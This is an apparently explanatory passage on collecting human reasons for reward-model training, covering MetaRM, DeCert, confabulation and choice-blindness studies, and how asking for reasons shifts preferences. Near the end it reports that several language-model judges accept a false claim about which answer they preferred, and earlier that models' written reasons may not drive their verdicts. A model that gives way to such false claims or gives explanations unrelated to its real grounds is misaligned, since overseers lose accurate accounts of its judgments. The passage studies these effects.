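Most preference datasets don't include people's reasons. Of the 164,000 comparisons used to train RM-NLHF, only about 36,000 did. For the rest, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that a human explanation would have produced. It makes this prediction from the question, both answers and the reward model's judgment. If the verdict is right, a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, but a prediction of 0.8 leaves the reward at 1, so a low prediction can't reduce the credit for a right verdict.

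MetaRM becomes less accurate as training changes how the reward model writes. The researchers therefore update it at every step, using the comparisons that do have human reasons. To test the method, they hid the human reasons for half of HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Reward for the half without human reasons | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
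|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM, trained once | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM, updated throughout | 55.5% | 63.6% |

The updated version did about as well as using human reasons for every comparison. Giving the bonus on half the comparisons and only a verdict reward on the rest, as in the first row, did worse than ignoring reasons. The researchers attribute this to conflicting rewards, because judgments of the same quality could receive a higher reward in one half than in the other.

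MetaRM can only extend the standards of the people whose reasons it learned from. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that the reasons in HelpSteer3 may not transfer to groups with different preferences, such as people from other cultures.

### Valid reasons that nobody wrote down

All these methods can penalise a model for giving a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little in practice, because strong models rarely fail their test. But for two of their three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanation itself after being told which answer people preferred, so strong models may pass because they tend to give the same reasons. On HelpSteer3, where the references came from people's reasons, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 12% of the time, compared with 5% and 8% on the other two.

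*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method that uses language models to score a judgment without a reference explanation. The models score whether the judgment's claims about the two answers are true, whether it covers the issues that matter, and whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.42, while their ordinary average is 0.6.

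When every sampled judgment reaches the right verdict, DeCert uses DPO to train the model to prefer the judgment with the best-supported reasons over the one with the worst-supported. In two models with 8 billion parameters, DeCert improved accuracy over verdict-only training by 2.7 to 3.7 points on RM-Bench and by about the same on JudgeBench. Adding the pairs in which both verdicts were right also raised a score for matching human reasons from 0.22 to 0.26, although the model had never trained on human reasons. These pairs gave the model extra training, which may account for some of the gain. Training on the same judgments ranked at random would test this.

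Reward models may not need people's reasons. R-Align improved reward models using references written mostly by a language model, and DeCert did so without references. The Qwen team argues that human reasons are still needed because even the best models recover so few of them. But this doesn't show that the missing reasons would improve a reward model, or even that they truly explain people's choices. Comparing training on people's reasons with training on reasons written by a language model would show whether people's are needed.

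### How reliable is the marking?

A language model also decides whether reasons match, and it makes mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 judgments they had labelled by hand. With human reasons to compare against, GPT-5-mini, which they used for training, was right on 42 of them, or 86%. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%. Without human reasons, it was right only 49% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the rates for named models, was right 92% of the time with human reasons and 73% without them.

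Wang, Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the choice of marker makes little difference, because two very different models gave nearly identical scores. But two markers that agree can both be too strict about a reason that is worded differently.

### Do the written reasons drive the verdict?

Even if a reward model's written reasons match people's explanations perfectly, that doesn't show that the model used those reasons to reach its verdict. For example, a network can write "because it is larger" while choosing by colour.

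Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's reasons at least depend on the answers. They edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for example by fixing an error, and checked whether the model's reasons changed accordingly. DeCert raised the share of cases in which they did from 65% to 89% for Llama and from 87% to 93% for Qwen. This shows that the reasons respond to the evidence but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, not that they reflect how the model reaches its decision. A more direct test would be to fix only the flaw the model cites and see whether its verdict changes, much like deleting a highlighted word to see whether a classifier relied on it.

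Another of their results suggests that something besides the written reasons still affects the verdict. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the trained Qwen model picked a different answer as better in 19% of comparisons, and the Llama model did so in 26%. Only the order had changed, so reasons about the answers' content can't fully explain those verdicts.

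## Do people's stated reasons reflect what drove their judgments?

The order of options can affect people's choices as well as reward models' verdicts. In a study that posed as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table, picked the best and said why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

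In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this study and others to argue that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. If they are right, many stated reasons are confabulations.

### Plausible theories instead of observed causes

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice are judging what could plausibly have caused it. Sheerness and knit are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but position on a table isn't. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may be applying a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after briefly checking that the people they most dislike weren't there.

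People overlook real causes and also report causes that had no effect. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. Memorising related word pairs raised the frequency of answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. In another experiment, students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

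Nisbett and Wilson accept that people will often be right about their reasons when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. But spurious cues are often implausible as reasons. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that, after accounting for length, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. An annotator who chose an answer for its neat layout might sincerely say they chose it because it was more thorough.

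A stated reason that did not drive an annotator's choice may still describe what the annotator thinks should matter, which could be what a developer wants the reward model to learn. But suppose an annotator chose an answer for its formatting and said it was more thorough. If that answer was actually less thorough than the other, training on the choice and the reason together would teach the reward model to mistake formatting for thoroughness.

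### Comparing stated weights with estimated ones

A more precise way to check people's reasons is to compare how important they say each feature is with how much it affects their choices. Suppose a renter divides 100 points among three features of a flat according to their importance. A researcher then offers the renter many pairs of flats that differ in only one feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weight of a feature is the log odds of choosing the better flat, ln(p/(1 − p)):

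| Difference between the flats | Points the renter gives the feature | How often the renter picks the better flat | Estimated weight | Estimated weight as a share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, $100 a month | 50 | 73% | 1.0 | 29 |
| Size, one room | 35 | 88% | 2.0 | 57 |
| Commute, 10 minutes | 15 | 62% | 0.5 | 14 |

The renter says rent matters most, but size has the largest effect on the choices. The correlation between the stated points and the estimated shares is 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In practice, flats differ in several features at once, and a regression separates their effects, but it can't if the larger flats always cost more, as with size and colour in the toy-box example.

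A low correlation doesn't prove the renter lacks self-knowledge, because the estimated weights depend on the size of the differences. If rents in the renter's city typically differ by $300, the weight of a typical difference in rent is 3 instead of 1, the shares become 55, 36 and 9, and the correlation with the stated points is almost exactly 1. The renter may have had $300 differences in mind. For a fair comparison, researchers have to tell people what range of options they are weighing.

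Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar comparison by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the participant. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The actual effect of a detail was the average rating with it minus the average rating without it. A separate group, who never read the application, guessed how each detail would affect someone's ratings.

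| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where the effect of a good academic record is obvious, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). For the other ratings, participants' reports had little or no positive correlation with the actual effects, yet they resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same commonly held theories. They propose that a correct report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Comparing annotators' own reasons with a stranger's guesses would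 apply the same standard to training data.

### Objections to the sceptical case

The correlations in the job-application study are uncertain because each is based on only five details. The −0.31 for liking is statistically compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79. The study also can't show whether the people most influenced by a detail were the ones who reported its influence, because each participant read only one version of the application. Repeated choices by the same person, as in the renter example, avoid that problem.

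Critics reanalysed the study and concluded that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that participants did have some access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They urged researchers to investigate when people have such access rather than whether they have it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. People in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so those who named another feature may have been partly right. People might report more accurately if someone trained them to observe their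 thinking or interrupted them while they were deciding.

Philosophers still disagree about what the stockings study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations misidentify what introspection is about. A possible example is a shopper who says a pair felt softer. The shopper may be accurately reporting a real impression, even if the pair's position produced it. The report would then describe the shopper's experience correctly but mislead us about what caused the choice. To predict choices between other stockings in other positions, a reward model has to capture the cause.

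### Reasons for a choice that someone else made

The stockings study shows a pattern across a group but can't show that any particular shopper was wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. An experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

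People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Even when the faces looked quite different and people could take as long as they liked, they noticed no more than 27%. The overall rate was still no more than 26% after including swaps that people mentioned only in the interview afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

Some of the reasons were clearly invented. People gave explanations such as "because she had dark hair" when the woman they had actually chosen was blonde. Other reasons fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence between reasons for swapped choices and reasons for real ones.

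As far as these raters could tell, a confident, detailed explanation is no more likely to be true than a vague one, so a developer can't remove confabulated reasons from a dataset just by discarding the ones that sound uncertain. This doesn't prove that the reasons people gave for their real choices were also invented. In a follow-up article, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) said that no experimental research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and presented the swapping method as a way to do so.

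Later experiments found very different detection rates, depending on what people were judging and when the researchers asked:

- In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% of swaps between sad ones.
- In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, they detected 19% of swaps at once and 61% by the end of the study.
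- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% at once and more than half in retrospect.

Some people who reported the swap late may have suspected nothing until the researchers' questions gave the trick away, but others may have noticed and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Their pupils widened when the wrong image appeared, whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to report it.

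Wider pupils alone don't show that someone consciously recognised the swap. The experiment also had more swaps per person than the original, which makes swaps easier to notice. If Grassi and colleagues are right, though, many of the reasons in these studies were not confabulations, because the people giving them knew they had chosen something else. That would make introspection look more reliable, but it wouldn't make the reasons better for training reward models, since a reason made up to be polite is just as misleading as one sincerely believed.

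### Swapping the answers that annotators chose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on people comparing chatbots' answers. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 never objected.

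In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, citing the line about brightness.

Such clear confabulation was not typical. Language models sorted the justifications by which answer they seemed to describe, and people reviewed the first round of results:

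| What the justification described | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself, with an objection | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page, which the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

More justifications fitted the original choice than the swapped answer. Participants whose justifications fitted their original choice may have remembered why they made it without noticing that the text on the page was different, and their reasons could even have been true. The vague justifications are little evidence for or against confabulation, because they would fit almost any answer.

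The experiment also tested memory. The justification page showed only one answer, without its original label (A or B), so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just preferred. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Many annotation tools keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much more obvious. However, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting is not enough to produce the effect, although people in that study detected 40.5% of the swaps, far more than in Wu's.

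Some of Wu's participants may also have noticed a swap without saying so, like those in the pupil study. Nine people who never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu considers the difference between staying silent and not noticing unimportant for training, because both produce the same data. That would be true if annotation tools swapped people's choices, but they don't. People in this experiment recorded their choices before the swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels.

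Wu studied wrong labels only in a separate experiment without annotators. Wu used a program to reverse between 10% and 50% of the labels in a preference dataset, then trained reward models on it. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 points, so developers could easily miss that labels were wrong. The experiment didn't measure how often annotators give wrong labels or whether their stated reasons are true.

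### Do annotators' reasons match the answers?

Movva and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in Community Alignment, a dataset in which some annotators explained their choices in writing. To find recurring differences between paired answers, their program turns each answer into a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and learns to describe the result using an average of four out of 32 features per pair. A language model then puts each feature into words, such as "emphasises actionable steps over abstract mindset advice".

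The program doesn't take the annotators' explanations as input. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of them against the features that were active in the same pair of answers, meaning those on which the two answers differed. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations. When it checked them against four random features that weren't active in the pair, 33.3% matched. If a third of the explanations that don't refer to an active feature match one by chance, about 41% of all the explanations do refer to one.

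Many of the annotators' explanations therefore referred to something that distinguished the two answers, rather than just giving general reasons for liking an answer. But a match doesn't show that this difference caused the choice. A person who picked an answer at random, then looked for something good to say about it, would also tend to mention a real difference. In Wu's experiment, one participant praised "a clear list of steps" in an answer they had rejected. The rejected answer did have the list and the chosen one didn't, so this explanation would probably count as a match.

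The lack of a match doesn't show that a reason was false, either. Many explanations were too brief to match anything, and the features capture only part of what predicts people's choices. Movva and colleagues also can't be sure that the features influence choices. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after accounting for length. Annotators may have disliked that emphasis or something else that tended to come with it.

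Each annotator's other choices could provide a better test. Movva and colleagues already estimate individual weights for the annotators in this dataset, so researchers could check whether people who say they want practical steps give them more weight than people who don't mention them. They could also remove only the practical steps from an answer and ask the same person to choose again.

### Judgments without a settled preference

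Comparing someone's stated reason with their other choices assumes that they have a fairly stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which use scales of about 100 points. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

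In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot. These figures don't show how common such ratings are in PRISM, because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also inferred the causes largely from the content. For example, they reasoned that a routine greeting gives people nothing to have an opinion about, but a careless click could produce the same ratings.

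If someone has no preference, a stated reason can't describe one. The annotator who rated the greeting 10 and later 100 could have called it too bland the first time and pleasantly simple the second. Sometimes people do have an opinion, but form it on the spot. One annotator rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what comes to mind. "Because it was balanced" might then accurately explain the higher rating but poorly predict what the same person will prefer next time.

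Inconsistent annotators can also affect the overall result. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful different requests were, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But part of the difference could also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the changed verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

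### Stable habits of explanation

People may explain themselves consistently even if their reasons are not always true. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) observes that annotators who choose the same label can explain it differently, though it studied only a few annotators and did no significance tests. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences persist from one example to the next. They used two datasets in which the same four people had labelled pairs of sentences and explained every label.

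The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the four people had written an explanation. Explanations of the same sentences tend to resemble each other whoever writes them, so the researchers first used a projection, like the one in ReCouPLe, to remove the part of each explanation's vector that lay along the vector for the sentences. In one dataset, the classifier identified the writer from a single label and explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 such pairs from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time.

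Some differences were stylistic, such as length, quotation, and how often people used words like "might". Others were in how people approached the task, such as how they handled missing information. The four people also used the labels at different rates, which helped the classifier because the vectors included the label. None of this shows that their reasons were true, since someone who always credits accuracy for choices they based on layout would also be very easy to recognise.

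Chen and colleagues then trained small language models to imitate each annotator, starting with ordinary training on the person's labels and explanations. Next, they used DPO to make the model prefer that person's explanation to one that another annotator had written for the same sentences and label. On the first dataset, the DPO stage made the imitations slightly easier to recognise but didn't improve predictions of the person's labels. Accuracy went from 63.8% to 62.7% for one model and stayed at 51.2% for the other. This stage wasn't designed to improve those predictions, since it compared explanations with the same label. Still, a model can evidently get better at sounding like an annotator without getting better at predicting their labels.

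## Does being asked for a reason change the preference?

Asking people to explain a preference can change the preference, so a developer who collects reasons may get different choices from one who doesn't. The reason and the choice may also be consistent but fail to predict what the person will want next week.

The best-known evidence is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' opinions of five strawberry jams with those of experts. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. Seven trained tasters had scored 45 brands for a consumer magazine on 16 qualities, such as sweetness and aroma. The students tasted the brands that ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Half of them then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote down why they had chosen their university subject.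 Everyone then rated the jams from 1 to 9.

The researchers correlated each student's ranking with the experts'. The correlation averaged 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. With only five jams, a small change in ranking can make a difference of this size. A student who agreed with the experts except for swapping the first and third jams would score 0.6, and one who swapped the first and fourth would score 0.1.

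### Less satisfied three weeks later

People who disagree with experts about jam may just have different tastes, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the test. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of the women then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

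| | Did not give reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |

An experimenter phoned the women about 25 days later and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Those who had given reasons were significantly less satisfied with their posters, even though the two groups had rated their posters about equally before choosing them. The least satisfied were those who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, but the researchers reached only six of them.

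A change like this would affect a reward model trained on the women's choices. If we treat the posters as two options, art and humour, the women who gave no reasons chose art 20 times out of 21. Under the Bradley-Terry model, art's reward is then higher than humour's by ln(20/1), or 3.0. The women who gave reasons chose art 14 times out of 22, which reduces the difference to ln(14/8), or 0.6. These estimates are rough because the groups were small, but the two sets of labels would clearly train different reward models.

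### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons think of features that are easy to describe and sound plausible, whether or not those features affected their first reaction. Someone may like a Monet without knowing why. When asked, they may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a boring subject, and then decide they like the painting less. Later they stop thinking about haystacks and like the painting as they did at first.

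The women's written reasons fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. Counting the reasons for and against would therefore put the humorous posters ahead, although the women who gave no reasons strongly preferred art. The women who gave reasons still rated the art posters slightly higher on average, so they didn't just count. But the attitude expressed in each woman's reasons correlated very closely with her ratings (0.93 on average).

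The MIT Press Reader offers another explanation for a similar correlation in the jam study: the students may have adjusted their ratings to look consistent. The experimenters tried to prevent this. They told participants in both studies that they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and later threw the reasons away. Participants put their ratings through a slot in a covered box, and the women chose their posters while the experimenter was out of the room. Some people may still have wanted to be consistent for their own sake.

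Whatever the cause, a developer can't detect this problem by checking whether the stated reason supports the choice. A woman who took the cat poster and praised its caption would pass that check. Her choice a month later, made without giving reasons, would be a better test. Wilson and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, the attitudes people expressed after analysing their reasons predicted their later behaviour poorly.

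### When the effect is weaker

People who know a subject well seem to be less affected. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken:

| | Art posters, no reasons | Art posters, reasons | Humorous posters, no reasons | Humorous posters, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer art courses | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| More art courses | 6.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Giving reasons reversed the average preference of the women who had taken fewer courses but had little effect on the others. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, partly because the first eight participants never answered the question about courses. An earlier study of political attitudes found the same pattern. This is probably because knowledgeable people's beliefs about a subject are mostly consistent with each other, so whichever reasons come to mind will support their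 original view.

The effect should also be weaker when there are few plausible reasons to choose from. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, where the features people can name are probably the ones that matter to them. Focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way. Practice may not help much, since people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

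The students in the jam study may also have forgotten some of what they tasted, because most of them tried all five jams before writing anything. In an early version of the experiment, five people gave their reasons for each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts, but such a small group is only weak evidence. Annotators can usually reread both answers while they write, which should reduce the problem.

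Wilson and Schooler's second study, in which 243 students considered which courses to take, had less clear results. According to the abstract, as in the first study, analysing reasons led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion, here the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. But according to AcaWiki's summary, *Thinking Too Much*, students who gave reasons did not rate the courses significantly differently from those who didn't, and the groups differed only in which courses they signed up for.

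There doesn't seem to be a large published replication of the jam study. Some well-known failed replications concern a different claim, that people choose better after a distraction because they keep thinking about the choice unconsciously. An experiment with almost 400 people found no such benefit. That result doesn't show whether writing down reasons changes a preference, but it counts against concluding from the jam study that people should think less.

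### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People who have to explain a choice may also pick the option that is easiest to defend. Psychologists use the term reason-based choice for the idea that people decide by looking for a good argument rather than adding up how much they value each feature. If people choose this way, an option that almost nobody wants can affect the choice between two others.

Suppose answer A contains nine useful facts and takes six minutes to read, while answer B contains six and takes two minutes. Some people will prefer A and others B. Now add answer C, which contains five facts and takes three minutes. C is worse than B in both respects, but it is still quicker to read than A. Someone who can't decide between A and B now has an argument for B, because it clearly beats one of the alternatives and A doesn't. Having to give a reason should make that argument more attractive.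 These invented figures show what might happen:

| Situation | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C | Estimated reward of B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| C added, no reason required | 44% | 54% | 2% | 0.20 |
| C added, reason required | 34% | 64% | 2% | 0.63 |

The last column is the logarithm of B's share divided by A's. When developers extend the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, they assume that this ratio doesn't depend on what else is available. Here the ratio changes although A and B stay the same, so the reward model would learn the effects of the answer set and the request for a reason as if they were differences between A and B. Showing annotators only two answers at a time avoids the problem of the third option, but they may still favour the answer with the more obvious selling point.

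Psychologists call it accountability when people expect to have to justify themselves to someone else. It could make annotators more careful when they don't know what a reviewer thinks, because they have to look for evidence that would convince anyone. But if they know the reviewer likes short answers, they can pick the shorter one and call it concise. The timing probably matters too, because people who learn about the review only after choosing can defend their choice but can't make it more carefully. The jam and poster studies don't show whether accountability has these effects, because the experimenters deliberately removed any audience.

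Annotators seem to give the kinds of reason their instructions emphasise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) found that explanations of choices between pieces of code were more likely to mention complexity than explanations in the other categories. It suggests this is because the guidelines told annotators to value readable code. This effect may have been intended. The explanations alone can't show whether the guidelines changed annotators' choices or only how they described them.

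### Do required reasons improve labels?

Requiring a reason could improve labels even if it makes people worse at choosing posters, because for many labelling tasks developers want a considered judgement rather than a first impression. For example, an annotator who has to say which statement in an answer is false may check a date they would otherwise have skipped.

There is only thin evidence on whether asking people for a reason changes their preference. *ER-Test* (2022) reports that agreement between crowd workers was 0.74 when they only labelled examples and 0.70 when they also marked the evidence for their labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Marking the evidence didn't make the labels more consistent. The researchers had already removed workers who submitted low-effort responses, so the experiment can't show whether having to mark evidence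 discourages careless work. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because people can agree on a wrong one.

The workers received $0.25 per example for a label and $0.35 for a label with evidence, based on rough estimates of how long each would take. At those rates, $350 buys 1,400 labels or 1,000 labels with evidence. Written reasons would probably cost more, since writing a sentence usually takes longer than marking a phrase.

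In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), workers judged statements about COVID-19 and had to justify their judgments using a web page. About half only copied text from the page, and nearly as many wrote only in their own words. Workers made fewer errors on statements where more of the justifications were in their own words. The researchers take this as a sign that those who write their own justifications are better workers. Written reasons may therefore help in choosing annotators, but the result doesn't show that writing a reason made anyone more accurate, because careful people may be more willing to write.

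Seeing someone else's reasons can change a choice for better or worse. In *Predicting Text Preference Via Structured Comparative Reasoning* (2023), people chose between two texts, read a program's comparison of them, and could then change their choice. Consistent comparisons led people to correct wrong choices, but comparisons from a weaker version of the program could mislead them. Giving annotators a ready-made list of reasons may influence them in the same way.

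### Defending a choice you never made

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that a false belief about a past choice may also change later choices. Wu cites a study in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices between faces, and people carried the false preference into later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. People in such experiments typically defend the swapped choice, but they also receive false information about what they chose. To isolate the effect of defending it, researchers would need a second group that receives the same false information but isn't asked for a reason.

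In ordinary annotation, the main risk is a mistaken click. An annotator who then has to explain the click may invent a reason and come to believe it. A button on the explanation page for changing the choice would help, as long as the developer records both choices.

Language models that judge answers can be less likely to accept a false claim about which answer they chose if they have written down their reasons. Wu had fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 compare two answers, then told them that they had preferred the other one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this claim 1.5% of the time when its written reasons were still in the conversation and 51.7% of the time when it had given only its verdict. Removing the reasons significantly increased acceptance in four of the models, but six almost never accepted the claim either way. Wu attributes the vulnerable models' earlier success in rejecting the claim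 to matching it against their own text, so these results are a poor guide to how people would behave.

### When and how to ask

Wu recommends considering having annotators state their criteria before they choose. This may be risky, because women in the poster study who wrote their reasons first were later less happy with their choices. The better order probably depends on what the label is for. Stating criteria first makes sense when annotators are judging which answer contains fewer errors, because they should check the facts before deciding. When they are judging which story they enjoy more, they should choose first and explain afterwards.

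Asking people for reasons can change their choices even if the question comes after each choice. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose an answer before explaining why, but after the first few comparisons they would have known that the question was coming. They could have started choosing whichever answer was easier to explain. A developer can reduce this effect by asking about a random sample of comparisons, and only after recording the choice. People would still know that they might have to explain any given choice, so the developer should also compare their choices with those of annotators who never have to give reasons.

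Asking for reasons for only a sample of the comparisons may also provide most of the benefit. Hwang and colleagues' reward model did almost as well with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons as with reasons for all of them, although people's reasons are more varied and may require a larger sample.

Free-text explanations favour reasons that are easy to describe, while a list can suggest reasons that hadn't occurred to the annotator. Rating every item on a list may be worse still. In Wilson and Schooler's course study, some students rated how each piece of information affected their interest in a course. These students distinguished less between good and bad courses, and AcaWiki's summary describes their choices as worse than those of students who wrote reasons. In many preference datasets, including HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rate several qualities before they choose.

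One compromise is to ask for free text first, then offer a list that includes "no particular reason". Short explanations take less effort to write but leave more out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* limited them to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Each quality that the researchers looked for also appeared less often in the shorter explanations.

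Close choices need the most care, since even a weak reason might change them. In Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward changed 40% of the smaller reward model's preferences, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference changed only 23%. Asking for reasons could push many close choices towards the same easily described feature, though it would not reverse all of them.

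Nobody seems to have tested directly whether giving reasons changes people's choices between chatbots' answers. Wu asked for reasons after the choice but had no comparison group that gave none. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to give reasons before choosing, after choosing, or not at all. Weeks later, everyone would judge the same pairs again without giving reasons. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in how often people repeat their original choice would take about 1,250 comparisons per group, and more if each person judged many pairs. Some of the questions should have answers that experts can check, because people who repeat a choice may be repeating a mistake.
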